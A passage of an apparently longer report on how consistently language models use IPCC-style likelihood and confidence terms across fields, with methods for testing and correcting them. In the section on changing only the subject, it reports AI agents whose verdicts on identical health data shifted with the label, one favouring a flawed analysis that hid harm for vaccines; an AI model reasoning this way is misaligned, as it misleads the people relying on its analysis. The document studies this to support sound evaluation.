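Other critics would change the system itself. According to Kause and colleagues, a 2017 study of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments by Mach and colleagues suggested simplifying the note while leaving room for different disciplines. Aven and Renn published a more basic critique in 2015. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* summarises their critique and a related one as objections that the panel relies too much on exact probabilities that the evidence does not support, and explains too little of the knowledge behind its low-confidence judgements.

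That paper proposes starting from the decision. A coastal plan might fail if the sea rises by more than a certain amount, such as 30 centimetres or a metre. The planner needs to know under what conditions, and how soon, the sea could rise that much. In the Sixth Assessment, Working Group I gave the range of dates at which a given rise might occur, as well as the usual range of rises for a given date. It also kept ice-sheet processes in which it had low confidence separate from its main probabilistic projections. This helps a planner prepare for a rise that nobody can call "likely" or "unlikely", but somebody still has to judge which possibilities deserve preparation.

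The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, has moved towards a single measure. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out an approach for all its areas of work. Assessors may choose their own methods, but they should express the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as possible in numbers, preferably as a probability, and describe in words any they could not include. Benford and colleagues prefer numbers because words are ambiguous and can imply value judgements that are not the assessors' to make. Many decisions also require comparing quantities, such as how much of a substance people eat and how much is harmful.

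During a trial year, every EFSA panel and unit applied draft guidance on uncertainty analysis to at least one assessment. Some people objected to the role of expert judgement in producing the numbers, and others thought some kinds of assessment didn't need an uncertainty analysis. EFSA's scientific committee kept the requirement for all assessments, arguing in part that decision-makers have to know how far they can rely on a conclusion.

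EFSA's example weakens the claim that different kinds of evidence always need different scales. But EFSA's assessors mostly answer questions about food safety. Benford and colleagues also limit their claim to well-defined questions, for which they think assessors can always give a subjective probability. Questions about the world economy's emissions in 2100 are much harder to define well.

### One word, several official meanings

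The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100%. EFSA offers its assessors "66–90% certain (likely)" as example wording, with the number first because readers then understand the statement more consistently. American intelligence analysts use "very likely" for 80 to 95%, so their "likely" must stop at about 80%.

| Body | Upper end of "likely" | Term for a probability of 85% |
|---|---|---|
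| IPCC | 100% | Likely |
| EFSA | 90% | Likely |
| American intelligence | About 80% | Very likely |

The percentages also measure slightly different things. EFSA's percentage expresses how certain the assessors are after combining all the doubts they could quantify, while IPCC authors can express some of their doubts as a separate confidence level. Two teams that agree completely about the evidence might therefore write "very likely, medium confidence" under the IPCC's rules and "66–90% certain (likely)" under EFSA's.

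A writer can safely carry a term from one scale to another only if its old range lies inside the new one. EFSA's "likely" (66–90%) can stay unchanged in an IPCC report, where "likely" means 66–100%, but the reverse isn't safe because an IPCC "likely" may refer to a probability of 95%. The American "very likely" has to become "likely" in an IPCC report, since some of its range falls below 90%.

Language models' training data probably includes texts written under all these definitions, as well as older IPCC reports, in which "high confidence" still had a number, and other bodies' adaptations of the panel's scales. Swart and colleagues mention two such adaptations, by the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment. Most training text that uses "likely" doesn't define it. If a prompt doesn't specify a scale, readers can't assume that the model's "likely" follows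 the IPCC's table, even in an answer about climate.

### How far is a model like a panel?

Definitions alone do not keep a panel or a model consistent. When Kause and colleagues asked IPCC contributors, many gave ranges outside the official ones, although most said they knew the guidance note. A model could also recite the table and still misuse it, because the table only turns a probability into a word. If the model overestimates its chance of being right about policy, it will choose too strong a word for its policy claims.

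Both panels and models also face evidence that differs in kind between fields, but a model's uncertainty can also come from imperfect recall. Chemists may have measured the boiling point of an obscure compound precisely, while the model can't recall the figure reliably. If it writes that the compound "probably" boils at 140°C, a reader could think that chemists are unsure. IPCC authors look the figure up, so their terms describe the state of the science. A model's hedges can reflect the science, its recall or both, in proportions that may vary with how much its training data covered the subject.

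In one respect, a model is easier to study than the IPCC's working groups. When Working Groups I and III use a term differently, the cause could be the evidence or the authors' different training. A single model can answer questions in both fields, which removes the difference between authors, although it may have learned each field's style. However, a model that many teams use could put the same bias into every chapter, whereas a chapter team that overuses "high confidence" mostly affects its own chapter.

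Researchers can also question a model thousands of times, which they could not do with volunteers. But asking a model the same question 1,000 times is like interviewing one expert 1,000 times. Adler and Hirsch Hadorn similarly warn that matching results from climate models don't justify a high probability if the models are not independent or all omit the same important factor. Consistent answers from one model should therefore never count as "high agreement" in the IPCC's sense.

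A panel changes its habits slowly. The writing team finished the IPCC's guidance note in November 2010, the panel accepted it in May 2011, and hundreds of authors then had to learn it. But the IPCC's numbers for "likely" have stayed the same through several generations of authors. A team can change a model's instructions in an afternoon and check the effect the same day. However, a developer may replace the model just as quickly, and the team would then have to measure the new model's hedges.

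The biggest difference is what researchers can check. In 2007 Working Group I concluded that, for a given scenario without climate policy, warming by the end of the century was "likely" to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of its main climate models. Mastrandrea and colleagues explain that the group had no formal procedure for combining the lines of evidence into this range and relied on expert judgement. Researchers may never be able to check the range directly. Swart and colleagues point out that all these scenarios leave out efforts to cut emissions, which were already under way, so the world the finding describes will probably never exist.

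Researchers can count how often a model's "likely" is right on exam questions, because those questions have known answers. They lose that check when the model drafts an assessment, because its sentence about warming in 2100 is as hard to score as the IPCC's. The assessment team then has to rely on results from exam questions, which may not carry over to open ones.

The IPCC's experience is thus a better guide to where a model's terms may drift than to how much they will. IPCC authors had trouble with doubts about the evidence, findings that depend on human choices, and claims merged from several fields, and all of these will come up in a model's drafts. Other causes of drift, such as having only evenings to write after a day job, do not apply to models. A model's use of "likely" in economics may also drift for reasons that interviews with economists would not reveal.

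### When is a change of wording an error?

One way to judge a change in wording between fields is to ask whether it would mislead a reader who knows the published definitions. For example, a model following the IPCC's scale might give both a flood and a fall in oil prices a probability of 75%. If it calls the flood "likely" and the price fall "about as likely as not", the second term is wrong, even if economists usually write cautiously.

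Overlapping ranges allow a subtler error. If both probabilities were 95% and the model labelled the flood "very likely" but the price fall only "likely", a reader would conclude that the economic forecast was less certain, even though the scale permits either term at 95%. The comparison is fair only if the model chooses between permitted terms in the same way in every field.

The evidence may require a model to change scales between fields, but the model should be responding to that evidence, not to the topic. Suppose it has a sound probability, from a formal survey of experts, that voters will accept a carbon tax. If it still avoids likelihood terms because the subject is politics, it is copying a habit of the field.

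Dropping a qualifier can also be right in one field and wrong in another, since IPCC authors may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. At the 2021 session, Germany's delegation asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that natural variability can be large in the near term or at low levels of warming. A model that dropped "virtually certain" would lose that reservation.

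When a model reports another body's conclusion, it should keep that body's term, even if the term clashes with those around it. A summary that covers both an IPCC report and an EFSA opinion will use "likely" in two senses, so the model should give the probability range or name the body each time. Harmonising the terms without telling the reader would make the summary less accurate, even though it would look more consistent.

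The hardest case is a model that has picked up the heavier hedging of social policy papers. This may do no harm in a draft for economists, who know how their colleagues write and can allow for it. But readers of an assessment that also covers rainfall and fisheries cannot be expected to know every field's habits, and they will take the extra hedging as a sign of weaker evidence.

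## How can a team test whether a model's terms hold across fields?

A team that uses a language model to draft or summarise an assessment can check before publication whether the model's "likely" is as reliable in economics as in hydrology. The team defines each confidence term, chooses the fields, collects the model's uses of each term and scores them. It then compares the scores across fields and decides which terms it can trust in each one. Scoring is simple if somebody knows the right answers, as with exam questions. For most assessment findings, nobody knows them, so the team has to score against a substitute.

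### Terms, fields and prompts

The team should define every term in writing before it sees any results. A likelihood term needs a probability range, such as the IPCC's 66–100% for "likely", and a rule for choosing between overlapping terms. A confidence term needs a description of the evidence that justifies it, such as several independent studies that use different methods and broadly agree. The team should also decide in advance how large a gap between fields it will tolerate.

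Narrow fields work better for this test than broad ones. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the average error within a question set was 16 percentage points for a mixture of exam subjects and 6 to 10 points for sets limited to mathematics, medicine or law. "Social science" is therefore probably too broad to test as a single field.

The questions should have the same format in every field and resemble the model's real work. Liu and colleagues turned their mathematics problems into yes-or-no questions and gave half of them a random wrong answer, such as 223 pages when the correct number was 624. Rejecting such an answer is a different task from choosing among several legal rulings, so a gap between results in mathematics and law may have little to do with the subject.

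The team must also keep the prompt the same, and should test with the prompt it will use for drafting. When Ulmer and colleagues had models play a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty.

Somebody then has to find the hedges in the answers. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two people sorted the wording into hedged, qualified and assertive. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

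κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of items and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Sadi and colleagues' raters started at 0.498, reread the definitions, scored the answers again and reached 1.0, which is perfect agreement. A team should therefore test its definitions on a small sample first, because a disagreement about what counts as a hedge could otherwise look like a difference between fields.

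### How many uses are enough?

Where answers are known, the team computes hedge accuracy separately for each field and gives each figure a margin of error. The Wilson formula works well for percentages, even in fairly small samples:

range = [ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of uses, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. Suppose 75 of 100 answers with "likely" are correct. Then *z*² is 3.84, the first two terms add up to 0.769, the part after the ± sign is 1.96 × 0.0444 = 0.087, and the divisor is 1.038. The range runs from 0.682 / 1.038 to 0.856 / 1.038, or about 65.7 to 82.5%. The lower end is just below the 66% minimum in the IPCC's definition of "likely", so these results do not quite establish that the model's use of the word meets that definition.

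Estimates of how often a term is right are much less certain when the term is rare. Liu and colleagues give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points for 10 uses, which falls to 10 points for 50 uses and 5 points for 200. These figures fit a hedge that is right about 84% of the time. For one that is right half the time, the usual formula gives 31, 14 and 7 points.

Comparing two fields takes more data, because both figures are uncertain. If the real hedge accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of uses needed in each field is roughly:

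*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 uses.

| Real hedge accuracy in the two fields | Uses needed in each field |
|---|---|
| 82% and 43% | about 20 |
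| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

A team would therefore quickly detect a drift as large as the one in the earlier invented example, 82% against 43%. Most teams lack the resources to detect a gap of five points, particularly since the table counts uses of one term, not questions. If the model writes "likely" in a tenth of its answers, a team needs 2,900 questions per field to collect 290 uses.

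Asking the same question ten times does not produce ten independent uses of a term. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, which compares how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, two of the six models gave the same rating every time they received the same prompt. Different questions about the same study are not fully independent either.

Testing many fields also produces false alarms. Five fields make ten pairs, so a team that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each pair will find, on average, one spurious gap for every two times it tests all ten. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per pair prevents most of these, but raises the number of uses needed to distinguish 80% from 70% from 290 to about 490.

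### From a gap to a decision

Finding no gap between two fields does not show that a term is consistent, because the sample may be too small to rule one out. Suppose "likely" is right in exactly 75% of its uses in both fields. With 100 uses in each field, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to +12 percentage points, so a team that tolerates a gap of up to 10 points can't yet accept the term. With 290 uses in each field, the interval narrows to ±7 points, and the team can accept the term.

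The team can accept a term if the whole range for the gap between two fields lies within the team's tolerance, and reject it if the whole range lies outside. Otherwise it needs more data, or it can leave the term out of comparisons between those fields. If it finds 80% in one field and 70% in the other, with 290 uses in each, the range for the gap is 3 to 17 points. The gap is then almost certainly real, but it may or may not exceed 10 points.

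### Hiding a known result

A team can bring the test closer to an assessor's work by giving the model a set of studies and asking it to predict the result of one it hasn't seen. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) does this in three areas of biology: the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes those cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits. The model reads up to 16 related results and gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. The researchers compare this probability with the result of an experiment they held back.

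GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four. But their probabilities scored no better overall than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low.

That result depends partly on the test's design. Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses in each field true, although the original data are not balanced this way. A model that gives most such hypotheses a low probability may be right about biology in general but look underconfident on this test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Teams should therefore keep each field's natural mix of true and false claims, or at least know how far their test departs from it.

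Results from tested fields may also be a poor guide to an untested one. Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, where it achieved between 26 and 70% of its performance when trained on all three.

An assessment team could hold back the newest study from each of its own reviews and ask the model which result is "likely". This test would work better for crop trials than for carbon taxes, where a new study often covers a different country and a different tax. The held-back study can also be wrong, so the test measures how well the model predicts study results, which is not quite the same as how well it judges the truth.

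### Changing only the subject

To check a confidence term, a team can describe the same evidence twice and change only the topic. For example, it might write that nine of twelve observational studies found an effect and three found none, once about fish stocks and once about household energy use. If the model assigns "high confidence" to one and "medium confidence" to the other, the topic changed the rating.

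Yang (2026) ran a data-analysis version of this test in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*. Four AI agents received 20,000 synthetic health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were identical in every run and contained a real harmful effect, but the exposure was labeled alcohol in some runs, a COVID-19 vaccine in others, and "exposure X" in the rest. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run and in 12% of the vaccine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts hardly changed with the label in this task or in a military forecast, but with election data it was more likely to find manipulation in Venezuela than in the United States.

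A shift of this kind may be reasonable, because alcohol is a known cause of this cancer and someone who already knows that should be more confident after seeing the same data. Yang therefore added data in which the exposure had no real effect. A flawed analysis, which adjusted for events after the exposure, hid a real harm in the original data and created a false one in the new data. GLM-5.2 preferred the flawed analysis in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs when it hid harm, but in 0% and 20% respectively when it created harm. An agent with a sound reason to analyse vaccines differently would have done so in the same way on both datasets.

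A team can use this design to test a model's terms by reversing the direction of the evidence. It should also tell the model whether to rate only the evidence described or to use everything it knows, because the two instructions can justify different terms. Including an invented label such as "exposure X" helps show which of the two real subjects changed the rating.

Stable answers can be a bad sign too. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 medical questions with evidence from randomised trials and replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models largely kept their answers, even when the trials had supposedly tested bowling balls or heroin. A prompt that urged scepticism raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 points for every model. These are older models, but any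 model that ignores the subject completely would still get a perfect score on the team's test. The team should therefore include pairs in which the term ought to change, for instance because the second description has fewer studies or more conflict between them.

The scale can also distort the comparison. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that models rated religious beliefs low before any expert spoke, which left little room for a further fall. A team that asks for probabilities can compare odds instead of percentage points, because equally strong evidence can shift two claims by different numbers of points. Tripling the odds raises one claim from 50% to 75% but another from 10% to only 25%.

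A more basic limit of swapping subjects is that both fields must be able to produce the evidence described. Nobody can run a randomised trial of sea-level rise, for example. The method therefore works only for kinds of evidence that fields share, and can't test how a model treats a long ice-core record or a year of interviews in one village.

### Comparing the model with blind experts

Experts can judge real evidence of any kind. The blind audit proposed earlier for IPCC chapters also works for a model if the team hides the model's confidence terms from the assessors. Mixing in findings written by people would keep the assessors from knowing which ones came from the model, though they may recognize its prose style.

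The model's agreement with experts means little until the team knows how often experts agree with one another. The best figures on this come from medicine, where many reviewers use GRADE to rate evidence as "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". Evidence from randomised trials generally starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as bias, conflicting results or imprecision, or raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

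Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, 2013) had 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by impression and then with GRADE. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (*From the Trenches*, 2012) applied GRADE to three reviews from their own centre. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, 2015) had two researchers grade each of 160 bodies of evidence with a version of GRADE. A more recent review of reviews, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, reports agreement for three pairs of reviewers.

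| Source | What the raters graded | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 16 outcomes, by impression | 0.27–0.31 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | The same outcomes, with GRADE | 0.66–0.72 |
| Hartling and colleagues | Drugs for bronchiolitis | 0.44 |
| Hartling and colleagues | Pain relief after hip fracture | 0.18 |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 160 bodies of evidence | 0.56 |
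| *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* | Reviews of language models in health care | 0.5–1.0, average 0.75 |

Explicit criteria helped a great deal in Mustafa and colleagues' study, but the reliability of 0.66–0.72 reported for two raters probably overstates how reliable one rater is. Reliability rose to 0.74–0.80 with three raters and 0.79–0.84 with four, almost exactly as the standard formula for averaging several raters predicts. If the two-rater figures are also for averaged ratings, the reliability of a single rater was only about 0.49 to 0.56, close to what Gartlehner and colleagues found. Discussing the grades in pairs to reach a consensus did not improve reliability.

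Agreement between raters can vary by topic even when the same centre uses the same system, which complicates comparisons between fields. In Hartling and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.44 for one topic and 0.18 for another. Different pairs of people rated each review, which may explain part of the difference. In the third review, on shoulder tendon tears, the raters agreed on 58% of the grades, but kappa was uninformative because one rater had given everything the same grade. The raters had most trouble judging precision, particularly where nobody had pooled the studies into one estimate, and they disagreed about whether a single study deserved "low" or "very low".

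A fixed target such as a kappa of 0.6 would therefore be too high in some fields and too low in others. If experts in one field agree with each other with a kappa of 0.4, a model that matches them at 0.4 is doing about as well as another expert. The team should also check the direction of disagreements, because kappa doesn't show whether the model rates economics too generously or too strictly. All these figures come from health research, and none of the studies had people from different disciplines grade the same evidence, which a test across fields would need.

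Agreement between models and people also depends on the rating tool. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models with human ratings of individual trials and found kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 with an older checklist, but only 0.06 to 0.13 with its successor. With either one, the team's results would reflect the checklist as well as the model.

The raters and the model must see the same evidence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), 22 open models did no better than chance when asked to state the strength of evidence behind short medical claims. But the models saw only the claims, not the studies behind them. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which the study sorted into evidence levels by ranking their automated risk-of-bias scores. A specialist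 who read only "the drug reduced pain" could hardly have guessed the level either.

### Checking against later research

A team can also check whether old findings held up. Gartlehner and colleagues graded 160 bodies of evidence and then checked whether each estimated effect stayed stable as new studies appeared. In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of reviews had said how often they expected estimates with each grade to stay stable. They expected at least 86% of estimates graded "high" to do so, and 71 to 76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They expected at most 33% of estimates with the lowest grade to stay stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. Overall, the grades predicted stability little better than chance.

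The shortfall for "high" is uncertain because only 17 bodies of evidence had that grade. If 12 of the 17 stayed stable, the 95% Wilson interval is 47 to 87%, which just includes the expected 86%. Any team that checks one grade in several fields will also have small samples and wide intervals.

In an IPCC version of the test, the model would rate findings from an old report using only the studies available then, and the team would compare the model's terms with those in the next report. The team must first define what counts as a revision. For example, Working Group I narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5–4°C in its next report, which changed the estimate without contradicting the earlier one.

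Whether a finding survives also depends on how much research follows. A finding about a neglected crop may stay unchanged for twenty years because nobody studied the crop again, which makes its field look more reliable than it is. A reversal does not always mean the term was misused, because the definition of "likely" allows up to a third of such findings to fail. The test may also overrate current models, since their training data may include the later studies.

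### Misleading results

Any test that uses published findings can mislead if the model has had access to more of them in one field than in another. Turning off web search and using recent findings reduces the risk. The team can also remove the evidence from the prompt, as Mo and colleagues did in one condition. If the model still produces the official term, it may have memorized the report or inferred the term from the finding's wording.

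Lacombe and colleagues describe the IPCC's confidence levels as coherently labelled, but authors in different fields may apply different standards. If they do, a model that matched every official label would reproduce the inconsistency.

To see whether a gap comes only from harder questions, the team should also report, for each field, the model's odds of being right when it uses the hedge divided by its overall odds of being right. If this ratio is the same in both fields, as in the invented example, difficulty explains the gap, but the hedge would still mislead readers.

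The team should score each field separately, because an overall score can hide opposite errors, as it did in the *ClimateX* test. Each field also needs enough sentences for its score to be reliable. The *ClimateX* test set guaranteed only five for each combination of report and confidence level, and if a model gets three of five right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 23 to 88%.

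A result holds only for the model version and prompt that produced it. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that they differed greatly in how well they ordered likelihood terms. The team should record the exact version, keep a set of questions unpublished, and rerun them after every update before anyone drafts with the new model. A rerun of 20 questions per field would detect only a drastic change.

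## Which measures keep the terms consistent?

If testing shows that a model's "likely" is less reliable in economics than in hydrology, the remedy depends on the cause. The model may have misjudged the evidence, misjudged the probability, or chosen the wrong word for the right probability. Most measures fix only one of these faults, so a team will usually need several.

### A written rule from evidence to term

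The 2010 guidance note leaves authors to decide how evidence and agreement combine into a level of confidence. Miersch and colleagues argue that the resulting ratings often rest on expert judgement that others could not replicate. Their framework covers quantitative studies of what a policy achieved after it took effect, evidence that Working Groups II and III increasingly need. Authors would start from systematic reviews, in which researchers fix the question and search method in advance, collect every study that meets stated criteria, assess the quality of each and combine the results. For topics without such a review, the framework includes interim steps that still improve a rating.

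In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx propose borrowing from GRADE, the health research framework. Their version, which they tested and refined with IPCC authors, guides a team in defining its question, summarising the evidence, rating the certainty and recording how it reached the rating.

GRADE reviewers rate one outcome at a time, such as deaths or days in hospital. Randomised trials start at "high" and other studies at "low", though training slides by Cochrane (2021), a network that reviews health research, note an exception for reviewers who judge bias with a tool called ROBINS-I. Reviewers then look for five weaknesses and can lower the rating by one or two levels for each:

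- Risk of bias: the way researchers designed or ran the studies may have distorted the results.
- Imprecision: there are too few data to pin down the size of the effect.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results conflict.
- Indirectness: the people, places or measures in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of rigorous non-randomised studies if the effect is large or grows with the dose. A final rating of "low" means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably does.

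Suppose ten studies compare traffic emissions before and after cities introduced a congestion charge. None is a randomised trial, so the evidence starts at "low". Emissions fell in all ten cities, and fell most where the charge was highest, so the reviewers raise the rating to "moderate". But all ten cities are in rich countries, so the evidence is indirect for a claim about cities worldwide, and the rating for that claim drops back to "low". The reviewers can keep "moderate" if they limit the claim to rich countries. With a written rule, a reader can see that the rating depends on the scope of the claim.

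The rule needs changes before it can serve a climate assessment. GRADE has four levels and the IPCC has five. GRADE's "inconsistency" refers to conflicting results, whereas the IPCC's "agreement" also covers whether specialists accept them. The starting levels are a bigger problem because researchers cannot run randomised trials on the planet's climate. A century of thermometer readings would start at "low", the same level as a handful of surveys. The IPCC workshop paper therefore suggests extra guidance for each line of evidence. However, if every field writes its own rule, each may define "high" as whatever its best studies already achieve. To check that the levels match, the fields would have to agree on some worked examples and rate them all under their own rules.

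The best evidence for written criteria is the study by Mustafa and colleagues, in which agreement between people rating medical evidence roughly doubled when they used GRADE instead of their first impressions. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* warns that the system "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Written criteria would still help a team that uses a model, because the team could ask the model for a separate answer on each of the five weaknesses and compare those answers with a specialist's. The comparison would show, for example, if the model is too lenient about imprecision in economics, which a single overall rating would hide.

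Most of the effort goes into reviewing the literature. Physical climate science already has large projects that run many models on the same experiments and pool the results. According to the IPCC paper, climate researchers have no comparable, widely used method for pooling observational and policy studies, and mostly rely on traditional literature reviews, which often lack a protocol and miss studies. A rule that depends on systematic reviews would therefore be easiest to apply in fields that have them, and other fields would have to rely on interim steps. Rapid reviews take less effort but are less broad or less rigorous.

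### A number from the model, a word from a table

A team can have the model output a probability and use a short program to look up the likelihood term, so that the model never chooses the term itself. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so the program needs a version that assigns exactly one term to each probability. The following table gives such a version for the seven main terms, using the most informative term wherever ranges overlap.

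| Probability of the outcome | Term |
|---|---|
| 99% or more | Virtually certain |
| 90% to under 99% | Very likely |
| 66% to under 90% | Likely |
| Over 33% to under 66% | About as likely as not |
| Over 10% to 33% | Unlikely |
| Over 1% to 10% | Very unlikely |
| 1% or less | Exceptionally unlikely |

With this table, 75% becomes "likely" whether the subject is floods or oil prices. The results of Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that many models would benefit from it. With the summary figures in the prompt, the models' word choices were no better, although their scores varied less from one story to the next. A lookup table means the model no longer has to choose the word. GPT-5.4 would benefit less because its likelihood terms were already consistent.

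The team has to ask the model for the probability of the outcome, not for its confidence in its own sentence. A model that writes "sea ice will probably shrink" may be 95% sure of that sentence while giving the shrinkage itself a probability of 70%. The 70% is the right number for the table. If the program receives the 95% instead, it will print "very likely" for an outcome that is only "likely".

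The table cannot correct a wrong number, and a model's numbers can be much further off in some subjects than in others. *ConfidenceBench* found that even some accurate leading models were poorly calibrated. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports results by question set for some small models that stated their confidence as a number.

| Question set | Calibration error, Llama 3.2 3B | Calibration error, Gemma 2 2B |
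|---|---|---|
| School science | 10 points | 8 points |
| Mixed exams | 11 points | 19 points |
| Common misconceptions | 37 points | 27 points |
| School mathematics | 22 points | 55 points |

A table would have turned Gemma's numbers into defined terms that were fairly reliable in school science but nearly worthless in mathematics, where it got only 19% of the answers right. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to what a team would see today. Readers may trust a defined term more than an ordinary "probably", even when the number behind it is no more reliable.

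The lookup takes almost no effort, and the team can print the probability beside the term, which helped readers in the experiments by Budescu and colleagues. But the lookup works only for likelihood, because the confidence scale has no numbers. The sources that the IPCC accepts for a likelihood also don't include a model's estimate of its own reliability, so authors should treat the term as a suggestion until they find a proper basis for it.

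### Correcting the number in each field

A team that knows how often a model's "80%" proves right can replace the number before it reaches the table. If it does this for all fields together, opposite errors can cancel out and go unnoticed, as they nearly did in the *ClimateX* test. To prevent this, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires calibration within every group *g* that the team cares about, for every stated probability *p*:

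share correct among claims in *g* given *p* = *p*

Suppose a hypothetical model gives 1,000 claims a probability of 80% each. Most are about hydrology, and 82% of those prove right. The rest are about economics, and only 55% of those prove right.

| | Hydrology | Economics | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims given 80% | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Claims that proved right | 738 | 55 | 793 |
| Share right | 82% | 55% | 79% |
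| Term before correction | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Term after correction by field | Likely | About as likely as not | |

Overall, 79% of the claims to which the model assigned a probability of 80% were correct, so a team that looked only at the total would see no problem. Correcting each field separately leaves hydrology at "likely" and moves economics down to "about as likely as not". If each field had supplied 500 claims, 68.5% would have been correct overall. Applying a single correction to both fields would then have made the probability too low for hydrology and too high for economics, and the term would still have been "likely" in both.

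The IPCC also sometimes uses "more likely than not" for probabilities above 50%, which would be more informative for a probability of 55%. But if 55 out of 100 claims are correct, the 95% range is about 45 to 64%. That whole range fits "about as likely as not", but its lower end is too low for "more likely than not". The team would need more claims before it could use the stronger term.

When the fields don't overlap, the team can split the claims by field and correct each set separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out. Multicalibration becomes useful when a claim belongs to several groups. A finding about flood insurance concerns both hydrology and economics. It may also be a projection, and the model could have a separate bias on projections. Correcting the economics claims would then also change some of the hydrology claims.

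Detommaso and colleagues handle this with a program that gives each combination of group and stated probability a score. The score is the combination's share of all claims multiplied by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the share correct. The program corrects the combination with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until all groups are within a set tolerance. In the invented case, economics scores 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.00625, and hydrology scores 0.9 × 0.02², or 0.00036. The program would correct economics first and, with a tolerance of 0.001, leave hydrology unchanged.

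This weighting allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With the same tolerance of 0.001, the typical gap could reach 10 percentage points in economics, which has a tenth of the claims, but only about 3 points in hydrology. An assessment team that wants a term to be equally reliable in every field should set the tolerance for each field separately and collect enough claims in the small ones.

The method also tends to overfit, correcting for chance patterns in the sample. A group such as "economics, projections, 80%" may contain only six claims, and four correct out of six is weak evidence about the next hundred. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling all claims at or below a given probability instead of only those at exactly that probability.

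Correcting confidence scores separately for each subject may not be enough to keep the terms consistent. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined computer security answers that had a 70 to 80% chance of being right, according to a predictor already corrected by topic. The average prediction was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the others. On the IPCC's scale, the predictor's scores would make every answer "likely" to be right, when the first group was "about as likely as not" and the rest were "very likely".

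Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. On four question sets answered by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this cut the Brier error (the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome) by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with correction by topic alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same. Even without topic information, the reasoning groups made the predictions better calibrated across topics than a single overall correction did. If this holds for stronger models, part of the apparent difference between fields may come from how often each field's questions lead the model to weigh several answers.

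A modest number of checked answers can correct much of the calibration error in a new field. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. In fields left out of its training, its calibration error was 27 percentage points. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns old probabilities into new ones, reduced the error to 5 points with about 100 checked answers from the new field. It did not restore the program's lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it keeps the answers in the same order, including those ranked wrongly.

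A team should check whether the corrected terms still separate stronger claims from weaker ones. At worst, a corrected model would give every economics claim a 55% probability and call them all "about as likely as not", which would be well calibrated but would not help a minister decide which claims to rely on.

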